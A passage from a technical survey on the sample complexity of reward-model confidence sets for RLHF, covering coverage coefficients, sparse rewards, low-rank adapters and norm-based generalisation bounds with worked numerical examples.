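In practice B may be much larger than 3. Latham and Moharrami fitted linear rewards to about 74,000 comparisons from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, using 768-dimensional sentence embeddings of length 1. The longer of their two fitted weight vectors had length about 116, which would make 1/γ_B larger than 10^100. Yet the average fitted scores they report are between −1.9 and −0.6. This is probably because the embeddings of two responses to the same prompt are close together, so it takes large weights to produce ordinary reward differences.

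Limiting the rewards themselves avoids much of this problem. According to Zhan and colleagues, the number of comparisons needed grows with e^(4BR) for the ellipsoid and e^(2r_max) for the likelihood set, ignoring logarithmic factors. If BR and r_max are both 3, the exponential factor is about 163,000 for the ellipsoid and 403 for the likelihood set. The likelihood set's slack depends on B only through its logarithm, so B = 116 adds less than 5 nats per weight.

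### Directions that the comparisons never vary

The radius limits disagreement only on the compared responses. What this implies for a policy depends on how its responses differ from the reference in feature space. Let m be the average feature vector under the policy minus the average under the reference. Leaving aside the limit on the length of θ, the worst-case score over the ellipsoid has a simple formula:

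worst-case score = ⟨θ̂, m⟩ − β·√( m′ Σ⁻¹ m ).

FREEHAND's minimisation is hard in general, but here it takes a single calculation for each policy. The square root, evaluated at the target policy, is the linear coverage coefficient C_lin. It is large when the target differs from the reference in a direction where the compared responses hardly differ. If the two policies' averages differ by 0.1 in a direction where the compared responses have a root-mean-square difference of only 0.01, that direction alone makes C_lin at least 10. Zhan and colleagues show that their coefficient, computed on the collected pairs, is never larger than C_lin.

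If no pair differs in some direction, such as politeness when all the compared responses are equally polite, the reward's weight on that direction stays uncertain however much data the developer collects. The formula then gives an unlimited penalty to any policy whose average differs from the reference in that direction.

Zhu and colleagues show why the reference matters with a single prompt and two responses, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The responses differ only in the second feature, so comparing them gives no information about the weight on the first. Without a reference, the uncertainty about the first response's reward is unlimited, because that reward includes the unknown weight. Using the second response as the reference cancels the first feature, and the coefficient is then at most 1.

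When some direction never varies, Σ has no inverse, so both papers add a small multiple ν of the identity matrix to it. This makes the penalty finite but adds a term proportional to νB² to the squared radius. Latham and Moharrami point out that a fixed ν leaves an error that doesn't shrink with more data, so ν has to fall roughly as 1/N.

Subtracting the penalty can change which policy is chosen. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which the policy chosen using only the best-fit reward has an average loss of at least 0.1, however many comparisons are used to fit it. With the penalty, the loss falls as 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. Their simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeated 100 times at each size, show the same contrast.

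Poor coverage is hard to avoid in high dimensions. Latham and Moharrami show that if the features have length at most 1 and both responses come independently from the same policy, the variances of the feature difference in all d directions sum to at most 2. The variance in the least-varied direction is therefore at most 2/d. For d = 4,096, a shift of length 1 in that direction has a coefficient of at least 45.

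If the variance were spread evenly and the target's average features differed from the reference's by 0.5, C_lin would be about 23. Even with the optimistic radius of 0.5, the penalty would then be about 11 units of reward. For B = 3, the limit on the weights alone keeps the error below 3. The bound is informative about such a policy only if the variance is concentrated in fewer directions and the policy moves mostly along those. Zhu and colleagues expect some concentration because, they say, the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually lie on a low-dimensional surface. Latham and Moharrami recommend computing the penalty for the policy at hand instead of relying on the least-varied direction.

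### Sparse rewards

If people's preferences depend on only a few of the features, far less data may be enough. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, assume that at most k of the d true weights are nonzero. They prove that with N comparisons, the best achievable squared error on the compared pairs is of order k·log(d/k)/N, rather than d/N without sparsity. If 7.5% of 4,096 weights are nonzero, k is 307 and k·log(d/k) is about 800, or about a fifth of d.

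The method that attains this rate has to consider every possible choice of k features, which is infeasible. A practical alternative adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, known as an ℓ1 penalty. Yao and colleagues prove two rates for it:

- Without any condition on how the features relate to each other, the squared error is of order √(k·log d/N), which shrinks much more slowly as N grows.
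- Under a restricted eigenvalue condition, it is of order k·log d/N. The condition says that for every weight vector concentrated on k or fewer features, the mean squared reward difference in the data must be at least half the vector's squared length.

The second condition is hard for a language model's hidden state to meet. It requires each feature to have a mean squared difference of at least 1/2 across the compared pairs. With 4,096 features, the mean squared distance between paired vectors must therefore be at least 2,048, but two vectors of length 1 have a squared distance of at most 4. A developer would need to rescale the features and ensure that no small group of them nearly duplicate each other.

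Sparsity also shrinks the likelihood confidence set. If BR = 1, a class that allows any 307 nonzero weights has a capacity term of about 1,100 nats for choosing the features plus 3,500 for the values of the weights. At N = 100,000, that is 0.046 nats per comparison, a tenth of the figure for all 4,096 weights and well below the 0.19 limit. However, the developer must choose k before seeing the labels. The ℓ1 method doesn't need k to fit a reward, but its error bound depends on k, so the fit alone doesn't supply a confidence set.

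The evidence that rewards are sparse is indirect. Yao and colleagues trained linear heads on a frozen Llama-3.2-1B, which has 2,048 features, and found that an ℓ1 penalty improved test accuracy. On the rm-static preference dataset, about 4.5% of the fitted weights were nonzero with 800 comparisons and about 7.5% with 3,200. A second dataset gave nearly the same percentages. But an ℓ1 penalty sets weights to zero whether or not the true ones are zero, and the rule for setting the penalty weakened it as the data grew. The rising count therefore suggests that the fit uses as many features as the data can support, rather than identifying a fixed k. Sparsity also depends on the coordinates. A reward that uses one direction in the hidden state may still need all 4,096 weights if that direction doesn't line up with individual features.

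### Training the features together with the head

Developers often keep training the whole network when they fit a reward model. Zhu and colleagues fix the features to simplify their analysis, but note that the makers of InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, could also train the whole network. Latham and Moharrami warn that the confidence bound does not automatically apply to jointly trained features, because its proof fails at several points in that case.

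The noise at the true weights is a sum of terms (p_i − y_i)Δ_i, where y_i is the label and p_i its true probability. Each term averages to zero because Δ_i doesn't depend on y_i. If the labels were used to learn the features, Δ_i does depend on y_i, so the terms may no longer average to zero and the confidence set can exclude the true reward, as it can when θ0 depends on the labels.

The curvature argument also fails. With fixed features, the log-likelihood is concave in θ, so a lower bound on its curvature limits how far the best fit can be from the truth. When the features are trained too, the reward is no longer linear in the trained weights, and distant settings of those weights may fit equally well. In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues treat nonlinear rewards under limits on the reward's size and its first and second derivatives, but there θ stands for all the trained weights, so d is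 no longer 4,096.

An ellipsoid around the final head contains only rewards that are linear in the final features. The developer searched the union of such linear classes over every feature map that training could have reached, and the true reward may belong to a different class in that union. Zhu and colleagues leave open how to construct a valid confidence bound when the features change slowly.

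As with θ0, splitting the comparisons restores the guarantee if the developer trains the features on the first part, freezes them, and fits a new head on the second. The ellipsoid is then valid only if the true reward is linear in those features.

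## Low-rank adapters

A linear head can only reweight the features that pretraining produced. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) also lets the features change, but it restricts the directions in which each weight matrix can move.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze a pretrained weight matrix W₀ with d₁ rows and d₂ columns, and add the product of two thin matrices to it:

W = W₀ + BA, where B is d₁ × r and A is r × d₂.

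Here A and B are matrices, and r is the rank. BA depends on only r combinations of the layer's inputs and changes the layer's output in only r directions. Training adjusts r(d₁ + d₂) numbers instead of the d₁d₂ in the full matrix, so a rank-1 adapter on a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 8,192 parameters instead of 16.8 million. Hu and colleagues start A at random values and B at zero, so BA is zero and training begins exactly at the pretrained weights. They also multiply BA by α/r, where α is a constant, to reduce retuning when they change r.

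To build a reward model this way, a developer trains the adapters together with a linear head. Setting B to zero recovers every reward that the head alone could express, so adding adapters makes it more plausible that the class contains the true reward, but it also increases the capacity term.

Hu and colleagues hypothesise that the weight changes needed to adapt a model have a low "intrinsic rank". They report that a rank of 1 or 2 can be enough for GPT-3, whose matrices have ranks of up to 12,288. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the 1.5-billion-weight model DeBERTa XXL averaged 91.1 when they trained every weight and 91.3 when they trained 4.7 million LoRA parameters. These results show that the smaller class contains good predictors for such tasks, but realizability requires the class to contain the true reward.

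### Counting low-rank matrices

The count r(d₁ + d₂) is slightly too high, because different factors can have the same product. For any invertible r × r matrix M, replacing B with BM and A with M⁻¹A leaves BA unchanged. A matrix of rank r has r(d₁ + d₂ − r) degrees of freedom (Candès and Plan, 2010, *Tight oracle bounds for low-rank matrix recovery*). At rank 1, the difference is one parameter per matrix.

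Bounding the covering number also requires a limit on the size of the change. Let S be the largest allowed Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). Any matrix of rank r can be written as UΣV′, where U and V have r perpendicular columns of length 1 and Σ is a diagonal matrix of r singular values. Approximating U and V to within ε/(3S) and Σ to within ε/3 is enough to approximate the product to within ε, because each error then contributes at most ε/3.

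Arunan (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation*, uses this argument for square d × d matrices. It gives a logarithm of the covering number of at most (2rd + r)·log(9S√r/ε). For a d₁ × d₂ matrix, the same steps give

r(d₁ + d₂ + 1)·log(9S√r/ε).

With adapters on K matrices, the logarithms add. The approximation errors also add, so each matrix gets a tolerance of ε/K.

FREEHAND needs brackets on preference probabilities, however, so we must convert errors in weights into errors in reward. Let Λ be a Lipschitz constant for this conversion, meaning that a weight error of size t in any one adapted matrix changes any reward by at most Λt. A bracket of size 1/N tolerates a reward error of 1/(2N). The capacity term is therefore at most the sum, over the adapted matrices, of

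r(d₁ + d₂ + 1)·log(18·N·K·Λ·S·√r).

Λ can be very large in a deep network, because a change in an early layer passes through every later one. If each of 32 layers can double the change, Λ can reach about 2³², or 4 billion. Kratsios, Cheng and colleagues (2025) prove a bound of this kind for fully connected networks, with the depth in the exponent, in *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters*. The capacity term depends on the logarithm of Λ, so the amount added per parameter grows in proportion to depth. In the 32-layer example, it is about 22 nats.

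### Adapters on an 8-billion-weight model

Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and a hidden size of 4,096. In each layer, the query and output attention matrices are 4,096 × 4,096, and the key and value matrices are 1,024 × 4,096. A rank-1 adapter on all four has 8,192 + 8,192 + 5,120 + 5,120 = 26,624 parameters per layer, or about 852,000 in total. A rank-16 adapter has 13.6 million.

The table uses a capacity term of log N nats per parameter, or 11.5 nats at 100,000 comparisons, and omits the other factors inside the logarithm. The last column shows how many comparisons the class would need to pass the constant-reward test with an 80% fit, where the limit is 0.19 nats per comparison.

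| Adapter | Parameters | Slack per comparison at N = 100,000 | Comparisons needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 on one query matrix | 8,192 | 0.94 | 560,000 |
| Rank 1 on all query and value matrices | 426,000 | 49 | 39 million |
| Rank 1 on all attention matrices | 852,000 | 98 | 80 million |
| Rank 16 on all attention matrices | 13.6 million | 1,570 | 1.5 billion |
| Rank 16 on all attention and feed-forward matrices | 41.9 million | 4,830 | 4.9 billion |

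The test allows only about 1,700 parameters at 11.5 nats each. Even a rank-1 adapter on a single query matrix has nearly five times as many, so lowering the rank can't make the class small enough, though some other adapter designs have only a few dozen parameters.

The omitted factors increase the capacity term, but their effect is small compared with that of the parameter count. For rank 1 on all 128 attention matrices, with S = Λ = 1, the full formula gives 19.3 nats per parameter instead of 11.5. If each layer can double a disturbance, it gives 41.4, and the slack rises from 98 to about 350 nats per comparison.

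A sharper proof might give a smaller capacity term. For the frozen head, Wilks' theorem suggested about half a nat per weight, but the theorem doesn't apply to an adapter when the true change has a lower rank than the adapter allows. For example, if the true change is zero, B can be zero, and then A has no effect, so the data cannot determine it.

In an idealised case, the data give a noisy reading of every entry of a large d × d matrix, with independent normal noise, and the true change is zero. The best rank-r fit then consists of the r strongest directions in the noise. Each direction raises the log-likelihood by about 2d nats and uses about 2d parameters, so the penalty is about one nat per parameter. Even with this penalty, a rank-1 adapter on all attention matrices has a slack of 8.5 nats per comparison and needs about 4.4 million comparisons to pass.

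The number of comparisons also sets a limit that no proof can remove. If the reward were linear in the weight change, each comparison would measure one linear combination of the adapters' entries. Candès and Plan show that with fewer measurements than degrees of freedom, some pair of different low-rank matrices gives identical measurements, even without noise. At rank 1 there are 8.5 parameters per comparison, so the same argument applies to the adapters jointly. The two weight changes might still give the same reward on every response, but the comparisons cannot rule out that they differ on new ones.

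With this many parameters, some adapter may memorise the labels. Suppose one gives nearly 100% probability to every choice people made, while the true reward has a log-loss of 0.5 nats per comparison because the choices are noisy. The slack must then be at least 0.5 nats per comparison to keep the true reward in the set. A slack of 0.6 would pass the test because it would exclude the constant reward, whose loss is 0.69 nats higher than that of the best fit. But the set would also contain every reward in the class that memorises the compared pairs, however badly it ranks other responses.

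### Charging for bits instead of precision

Computers store each parameter in a fixed number of bits, so adapters can be counted without a Lipschitz constant. At 16 bits per parameter, an adapter with p parameters has at most 2^(16p) settings. The simple slack for a finite class, log(m/δ), then grows by 16·log 2 = 11.1 nats per parameter, whatever the depth of the network. The true reward must be a reward that 16-bit parameters can express, or very close to one.

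This gives almost the same slack as the table. Storing each parameter in fewer bits reduces the slack proportionally, but even at one bit per parameter, rank 1 on all attention matrices has a slack of 5.9 nats per comparison, about 30 times the limit. A one-bit class could have about 28,000 parameters before its slack exceeded the limit.

Cadenhead, McGee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LoRA*, also charge for bits, but through mutual information. The mutual information between the training data and the trained adapter measures how much the adapter reveals about the particular sample. If it reveals little, the model can't have overfitted much. An adapter with p parameters of q bits each can carry at most qp bits, so the average gap between the true and the training loss is at most

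√( 2σ²·q·p·log 2 / N ),

where σ measures how much the loss varies and is at most 1/2 for a loss between 0 and 1. Cadenhead and colleagues take q = 32, which charges 22.2 nats per parameter. For LoRA, p is r(d₁ + d₂) summed over the adapted matrices. If a developer trains k adapters in sequence and merges each into the weights before starting the next, the count is multiplied by k.

With rank 1 on all attention matrices and 100,000 comparisons, the bound is 9.7. A loss between 0 and 1 can't have a gap above 1, so the bound is vacuous until there are about 9.4 million comparisons.

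Cadenhead and colleagues bound the error of the whole network by adding a correction for the pretrained weights, and this correction doesn't shrink with more data. It is unnecessary if those weights are independent of the labels, because the weights then act as constants and the mutual-information argument applies directly to the complete model. Like the earlier bounds on training runs, the result covers only the trained model, not the other rewards in a confidence set.

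In experiments, the gap does not consistently shrink as fewer parameters are trained. Cadenhead and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on CLUTRR, a test of reasoning about family relationships. The gap grew as they trained fewer parameters, from 2.53 with every weight trained to 2.66 with LoRA and 2.90 with half of each adapter frozen. For a small image model on the OfficeHome dataset, the order was closer to what the bounds suggest, with a gap of 0.49 for full fine-tuning and 0.07 for LoRA.

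### Freezing one factor at random

A developer can make the class smaller by drawing A at random, freezing it and training only B. On the 8-billion-weight model, this reduces the trained parameters for rank 1 on all attention matrices from 852,000 to about 328,000. Freezing a factor also limits Λ, because when both factors change, the product's sensitivity to one grows with the size of the other, as Kratsios and colleagues point out.

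Kratsios and colleagues prove a guarantee for fully connected networks with T hidden layers. They assume that:

- the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the activation function is ReLU or a bounded Lipschitz function;
- every entry of the trained factor stays below a fixed limit;
- the loss lies between 0 and 1 and changes no faster than the network's output;
- the training examples are independent of each other and of the frozen random factor.

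With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the true and the training loss is then at most

24·√(qH/N) + √( 8·log(2/(1 − √(1−δ))) / N )

for every network in the class at once. Here q is the number of trained parameters and H is a factor that grows in proportion to depth and with the logarithm of the weight sizes. Ignoring logarithms, the gap shrinks as √r/√N. Earlier work had bounded only the average gap over many draws of the random factor, while this bound covers a single run. The theorem freezes B and trains A, but Kratsios and colleagues note that it also holds the other way round.

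The constants are too large for reward models of this size. Even if H were only 1 and the result extended to transformers, 328,000 parameters would need about 190 million comparisons before the first term fell below 1. A confidence set would need far more. If training and true losses never differ by more than g, the true reward's average log-loss exceeds the best fit's by at most 2g, so a slack of 2g per comparison is enough to keep the true reward in the set. With 100,000 comparisons, the formula keeps that slack below 0.19 only for classes with fewer than two parameters. Counting brackets gives a much smaller slack for small classes, because the slack then shrinks roughly as 1/N rather than 1/√N.

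Kratsios and colleagues say their lower bound matches the upper one, at 1/√N. The theorem as stated shows only that the largest gap in the class is likely to exceed 1/N, which is much weaker, and it doesn't show that the gap must grow with the rank. In their experiments, which fine-tuned the image and text model CLIP to classify images, the gap generally rose with the rank, but more slowly than √r.

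Freezing A may exclude the true reward. Suppose the true reward requires a layer to respond to one direction in its 4,096-dimensional input space. A random A of rank 16 captures on average only 16/4,096, or 0.4%, of that direction's squared length. This matters less if the inputs are redundant or adapters in other layers can compensate.

Some evidence suggests that adapters with a frozen random factor can often match ordinary LoRA. Cadenhead and colleagues compared methods on Llama 3 8B at rank 16, averaging over three runs. The frozen random factor scored 88.5% on the science questions of OpenBookQA and 51.7% on CLUTRR, while ordinary LoRA scored 87.5% and 48.7%. A fixed A that selects the first 16 inputs of each layer scored 87.3% on OpenBookQA and 55.5% on CLUTRR. These tasks did not involve fitting a reward to comparisons, and a method can match LoRA's accuracy while making large errors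 on particular kinds of response.

### Choosing the rank

Setting an adapter's rank too low can exclude the true reward, but raising the rank widens the confidence set. In a preprint, Arunan studies this trade-off for one adapted d × d matrix. The analysis assumes realizability, meaning that some change of rank r* gives the best possible predictions, and that the loss rises quadratically with distance near this change. Under these assumptions, if the allowed rank r is at least r*, the expected loss of the best fit to n examples exceeds the minimum by order rd/n, up to a logarithmic factor.

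The explicit constants are again large. With every problem-dependent quantity set to 1, the bound for rank 1, d = 4,096 and 100,000 examples is about 15,000. The constant is also slightly wrong, because the proof rounds a factor of 55,296 to 2¹⁵, which is only 32,768.

If an adapter's rank is below that of the true change, the error has a floor that more data cannot lower. Arunan derives this floor for trace regression, in which each example gives a random linear combination of the true change's entries plus noise. The best approximation of rank r keeps the r largest singular values, and the floor is half the sum of the squares of the others. In one example, d is 512, there are 10,000 examples, and the true change has eight singular values of 1. With the constant in the rate set to 1, the predicted error is 3.1 at rank 2, 0.41 at rank 8 and 3.3 at rank 64, so choosing eight times the true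 rank gives about the same error as choosing a quarter of it.

Two of Arunan's theorems conflict when r is greater than r*. Theorem 2 states that any method whose output has rank at most r has a worst-case error of at least order rd/n, even if the true change has the lower rank r*. Theorem 4 states that one such method achieves an error of order r*d/n, up to logarithmic factors. If the true rank is 1 and the allowed rank is 64, the worst-case error is at least of order 64d/n under Theorem 2 but only about d/n under Theorem 4.

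The proof of Theorem 2 resolves the conflict because it builds its hard cases from true changes of rank r, and so covers only r = r*. Allowing a higher rank cannot by itself force a larger error, because a method can always return a lower-rank answer. Theorem 4 uses such a method, which penalises the sum of the singular values before cutting the result to rank r.

The penalty helps to choose one good fit, but a high rank can still hurt FREEHAND because the slack of its confidence set depends on the allowed rank, even if the true rank is lower.

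Arunan tests the theory on simulated data with d = 64, a true rank of 4 and 2,000 examples. The unpenalised method's error is 0.33 at rank 4 and 1.83 at rank 32, which is much worse than the error of 0.5 from not adapting at all. With the penalty, the error stays at 0.27 for every rank from 4 up. However, the unpenalised method averages the random matrices weighted by their outcomes and truncates the result, which equals the best fit only under ideal conditions that 2,000 examples don't come close to meeting. The simulation may therefore overstate how much a high rank increases the error.

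The preprint also reports 168 LoRA runs on real language models, covering three model-task combinations, eight ranks from 1 to 128, and seven random seeds. Each run used only 500 training examples.

| Model and task | Best rank | Validation loss at best rank | Validation loss at rank 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, film-review sentiment | 8 | 0.385 | 0.519 |
| DistilBERT, paraphrase detection | 32 | 0.574 | 0.637 |
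| RoBERTa, film-review sentiment | 32 | 0.271 | 0.642 |

For both sentiment tasks, the increase at rank 128 has a p-value of 0.016, the smallest that seven pairs of runs can produce in a two-sided test. The increase for paraphrase detection could easily be due to chance. Arunan also picked each best rank using the same validation losses, which makes the increases look somewhat larger than they are.

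The rise at high ranks may come from unstable training rather than overfitting. Hu and colleagues divide the adapter's output by r, but Arunan sets α = r, which cancels the division. Arunan also keeps the learning rate the same throughout, so higher-rank adapters can make larger changes at each step, which may make training unstable. Either instability or overfitting could explain why RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 90% at rank 32 to 65% at rank 128.

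None of the 168 runs trained a reward model, and the theory doesn't apply to any of them because it requires more examples than parameters. RoBERTa's best adapter had about 1.2 million parameters, more than 2,000 per training example, and still classified 90% of new reviews correctly. A trained adapter can evidently predict well even when its class is far too large for a useful bound, but that does not reduce the slack that FREEHAND needs.

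## Weights kept near their pretrained values

Unlike an adapter, a norm ball lets fine-tuning change all p weights in any direction, as long as the total change Δ has length at most D. How much a small D helps depends on where D appears in the capacity term.

### Distance inside and outside the logarithm

Let Λ be the Lipschitz constant for all the weights together, so that a change of length t moves any reward by at most Λt. The covering argument for the linear head carries over, with D in place of B and Λ in place of R, and gives a capacity term of at most

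p·log(1 + 4NΛD).

With 8 billion weights, 100,000 comparisons and ΛD = 1, each weight adds 12.9 nats to the capacity term, for a total of 103 billion. Making the ball's radius a thousand times smaller lowers this to 6.0 nats per weight and 48 billion in total. Both totals far exceed the 19,300 nats that the constant-reward test allows with an 80% fit. The capacity term reaches zero once ΛD is below 1/(2N), because a single bracket then holds the whole ball, but at that size no reward in the class differs from the pretrained one by more than 0.000005.

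Another kind of cover depends on the size of the change and hardly at all on the number of weights. Suppose that every allowed change in reward is a weighted average of M fixed changes, each with a root-mean-square size of at most A on the data. Draw k of the M changes at random, using the weights of the average as probabilities, and take their plain mean. It typically misses the intended change by about A/√k, so k = (A/ε)² draws are enough for precision ε. There are at most M^k possible draws, which gives

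log of the covering number ≤ (A/ε)²·log M.

This is Maurey's sparsification argument. M can be as large as twice the number of weights, since each weight can be raised or lowered. For 8 billion weights, the logarithmic factor is then only log(16 billion), or 23.5. The quantity A is roughly the distance D times the network's sensitivity, so halving D divides the capacity term by four. At A = 1 and ε = 0.05, the norm-based term is 9,400 nats, while counting parameters at the same precision gives about 30 billion nats.

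### Precision 1/N is too fine

FREEHAND requires a precision of 1/N, and at that precision the norm-based term is of order A²N². With A = 1 and 100,000 comparisons, the term is 10 billion nats even without the logarithm. Passing the constant-reward test would require A to be below 0.0014, but predicting a preference with 80% probability requires a reward difference of 1.39. A class with A that small contains no useful reward unless the pretrained reward already fits well.

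At precision 1/N, using brackets introduces a factor of at most e into the proof. Coarser brackets of size ε raise this to at most e^(Nε), which adds up to Nε nats to the slack. They may still be better, because they lower the capacity term much faster than they increase the slack. For A = 1, the sum A²/ε² + Nε is smallest at ε = 0.027, where it is about 4,100 nats, or 0.04 nats per comparison.

A finer argument works at several precisions at once and lets errors of opposite sign cancel, which reduces the cost of coarseness to order Nε². Setting A²/ε² equal to Nε² gives

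ε² = A/√N.

The mean squared error in predicted probabilities is then of order A/√N, and the slack is of order A√N, up to logarithms. For A = 1 and N = 100,000, the slack is about 316 nats, or 0.003 per comparison. FREEHAND's error bound is proportional to the square root of the slack per comparison, so halving the bound now takes 16 times as many comparisons instead of four times as many.

### Covers on the sample and covers everywhere

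A bracket must hold for every pair of responses, including pairs that nobody compared. Many norm-based results don't provide such brackets because they bound a weaker quantity, the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the members of a class can line up with random signs on one given set of inputs.

The slack can do without them, however. Fix the compared pairs, so that only the labels are random. Let y be 1 if the first response won and 0 otherwise, let p be its true probability of winning, and let u and u* be the reward differences under a candidate r and under the true reward r*. The Bradley–Terry likelihood then satisfies

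L(r) − L(r*) = Σ (y − p)(u − u*) − (a sum that is never negative).

A wrong reward can therefore beat the true one by at most the first sum, which depends only on how the class behaves on the N collected pairs.

Suppose the reward model is a linear head on frozen features of length at most 1. The noise vector Σ (y − p)Δ_i, where Δ_i is the feature difference in comparison i, has an expected length of at most √N. By a standard concentration inequality, its length is below 3.45·√N with 95% probability. Two heads in a ball of radius D are at most 2D apart, so a slack of 6.9·D·√N is enough. At D = 1 and N = 100,000, this is 2,180 nats, or 0.022 per comparison.

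The norm-based slack does not depend on the feature dimension. The same head needed a slack of 0.53 under bracket counting and failed the test. With the norm-based slack, it passes at 100,000 comparisons for any radius up to about 8.8, and the proof holds for finite samples. This slack is almost the same as the estimate from Wilks' theorem, which came without a guarantee. In very large samples, bracket counting again gives the smaller slack, because its slack grows with log N while the norm-based slack grows with √N.

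### Products of layer norms

In a deep network, sensitivity is much harder to control. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, measured each weight matrix against a reference matrix fixed in advance. They suggest the identity for residual networks and zero for AlexNet, an early image classifier. Pretrained weights also qualify, provided they are independent of the labels. If s_i limits the spectral norm of layer i (the most it can stretch a vector) and b_i limits its distance from the reference, then

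A = (s₁·s₂·…·s_K)·( Σ (b_i/s_i)^(2/3) )^(3/2)

for K layers with activation functions that never stretch their input. The logarithm of the covering number is at most A²X²·log(2W²)/ε², where X is the root-mean-square length of the inputs, W the largest width, and ε the root-mean-square error over the sample. If every b_i is zero, so is A.

The distance here is the sum of the row lengths of the change in the weights. This hides some dependence on width, because when a change is spread evenly over a matrix's 4,096 rows, the distance is 64 times the change's Frobenius norm.

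Suppose a fully connected network has 32 layers of width 4,096 and inputs of length 1, and its weights move by 0.03, the limit found earlier for 3,000 steps of clipped gradient descent. If the change is spread evenly over the layers and every spectral norm is 1, A is about 61. With constants omitted but the factor log(2W²) kept, the slack is 0.8 nats per comparison, about four times the limit for an 80% fit. If every spectral norm is 2, their product is 4.3 billion and the slack is about 1.7 billion nats per comparison.

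Bartlett and colleagues used their bound to compare networks rather than to produce a single number. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The product of spectral norms rose and fell with the gap between test and training error, but the length of the weight vector did not. They also divided each margin (the lead of the correct class over the runner-up) by the network's complexity. On this scale, random labels looked harder than true ones, and CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, looked as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels. These results are correlations, and they don't test distance from pretrained weights because the experiments used zero as the reference point.

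*Explaining generalization in deep learning* points out that such bounds are not valid unless the margins are normalised, since rescaling the weights can enlarge the margins. In a Bradley–Terry reward model, the reward scale already has a meaning because it sets the predicted probabilities, so A enters the slack directly.

Gouk and colleagues bound the Rademacher complexity without a cover. Apart from constants and a logarithm of the input dimension, the gap between true and training loss is at most

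(2B₁·2B₂·…·2B_K)·( D₁/B₁ + … + D_K/B_K ) / √N,

where B_j limits the norm of layer j and D_j its distance from the pretrained layer. Both use the largest absolute row sum of a matrix. The distances enter as a simple sum, but the product contributes a factor of 2 for each layer even when all the norms are 1.

Realistic norms are far larger. A row of 4,096 normally distributed entries with length 1 has an absolute sum of about 51. Over 32 layers, the product is about 10⁶⁴, and no distance practical for training is small enough to offset it. Gouk and colleagues evaluated their bounds on a small image network trained on handwritten digits, measuring distance from random initial weights. The row-sum version was orders of magnitude tighter than the alternatives, but they judged all the bounds too loose to guarantee performance.

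Researchers developed these bounds for fully connected and convolutional networks. The theorems assume a fixed function between one weight matrix and the next, but attention multiplies activations by one another, so the theorems don't apply directly to a transformer.

### How far training moves the weights

Distance from the starting point may be the right quantity to limit, even if the resulting bound is loose. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, explain why distance from zero is the wrong quantity. The Frobenius norm of a randomly initialised layer grows with the square root of its width, so a bound based on weight norms gets worse as the network gets wider. This happens even for an untrained network, whose training and test errors barely differ because it has not been fitted to any data.

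In one study, networks with four hidden layers were trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, with varying widths, numbers of examples and shares of wrong labels. The distance the weights moved from their starting values stayed roughly constant or fell as the width increased. It rose with the share of wrong labels, and more steeply when there were more examples. This supports limiting the distance to guard against memorisation, because the weights have to move further to fit wrong labels.

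The distance D also grew with the number of examples N, typically at a rate between N^0.25 and N^0.4. For networks without activation functions, Nagarajan and Kolter prove a width-independent bound that grows as (D + 1)^K/√N for K layers. If the same bound held for their five-layer networks, and D grew as N^0.25 from a value well above 1, the bound would get worse with more data, growing as N^0.75. They left open whether any width-independent bound of this kind holds for networks with activation functions.

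In *Improved Regularization and Robustness for Fine-tuning in Neural Networks*, Li and Zhang (2021) fine-tuned ResNet-18, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, on seven image datasets. The weights changed little relative to their pretrained values, and the later layers moved much further than the early ones. Using the same limit on movement for every layer affected only the later layers in their experiments, so they recommend a limit that increases by a constant factor from each layer to the next.

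Enforcing a limit can improve accuracy even when the corresponding bound is useless. Gouk and colleagues fine-tuned the larger ResNet-101 to distinguish types of aircraft, with five random seeds per method. Accuracy was 51.8% without a limit, 60.2% with a penalty on squared distance from the pretrained weights, 69.6% with a hard limit on the Frobenius distance, and 72.0% with a hard limit on the row-sum distance. On a dataset of pets, too tight a limit led to underfitting, and a looser one allowed some overfitting. These results support hard limits as a training method, but the experiments did not involve preference comparisons or confidence sets.

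### Replacing the product with measured curvature

PAC-Bayes bounds give a similar capacity term by adding noise to the weights. They use a prior distribution over weights, chosen before seeing the labels, and increase with the divergence between that prior and a second distribution centred on the trained weights. If both are normal with standard deviation τ, with the prior centred on θ0 and the second distribution on θ0 + Δ, the divergence is ‖Δ‖²/(2τ²). A larger τ reduces the divergence, but the noise must not change the network's output by more than ε. So τ can be at most about ε divided by the sensitivity, and the divergence is again of order (distance × sensitivity/ε)².

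Li and Zhang derive such a bound for fine-tuning with a separate limit D_i on how far each layer can move. Their sensitivity term contains the product of (B_j + D_j) over all layers, where B_j limits the spectral norm of the pretrained layer. For the 32-layer network above, with spectral norms just above 1 and a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is about 4.5 at 100,000 examples. Because the bound shrinks only as N^(−1/4) after optimising over ε, it would take about 40 million examples to bring it below 1. With spectral norms of 2, the bound at 100,000 examples is about 200,000.

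Ju, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees*, avoid the product by measuring sensitivity at the trained weights. The Hessian H_i, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to layer i, shows how quickly noise in each direction increases the loss. Directions in which the loss is flat can tolerate a lot of noise, so movement along them costs little. If v_i is the change in layer i written as a vector, choosing the best noise for each layer gives a gap of about

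Σ √( C · max v_i′ H_i⁺ v_i ) / √N.

The sum runs over the layers, and the maximum runs over all possible examples. H_i⁺ keeps only the upward-curving directions, and C is a cap on the loss. A large move along flat directions can add less to the sum than a small move along steep ones.

The table shows the values Ju and colleagues calculated for ResNet-50 on two image tasks and for the language model BERT on two text tasks, paraphrase detection (MRPC) and film-review sentiment (SST-2). The last column gives the log-loss, in nats, of giving every class equal probability.

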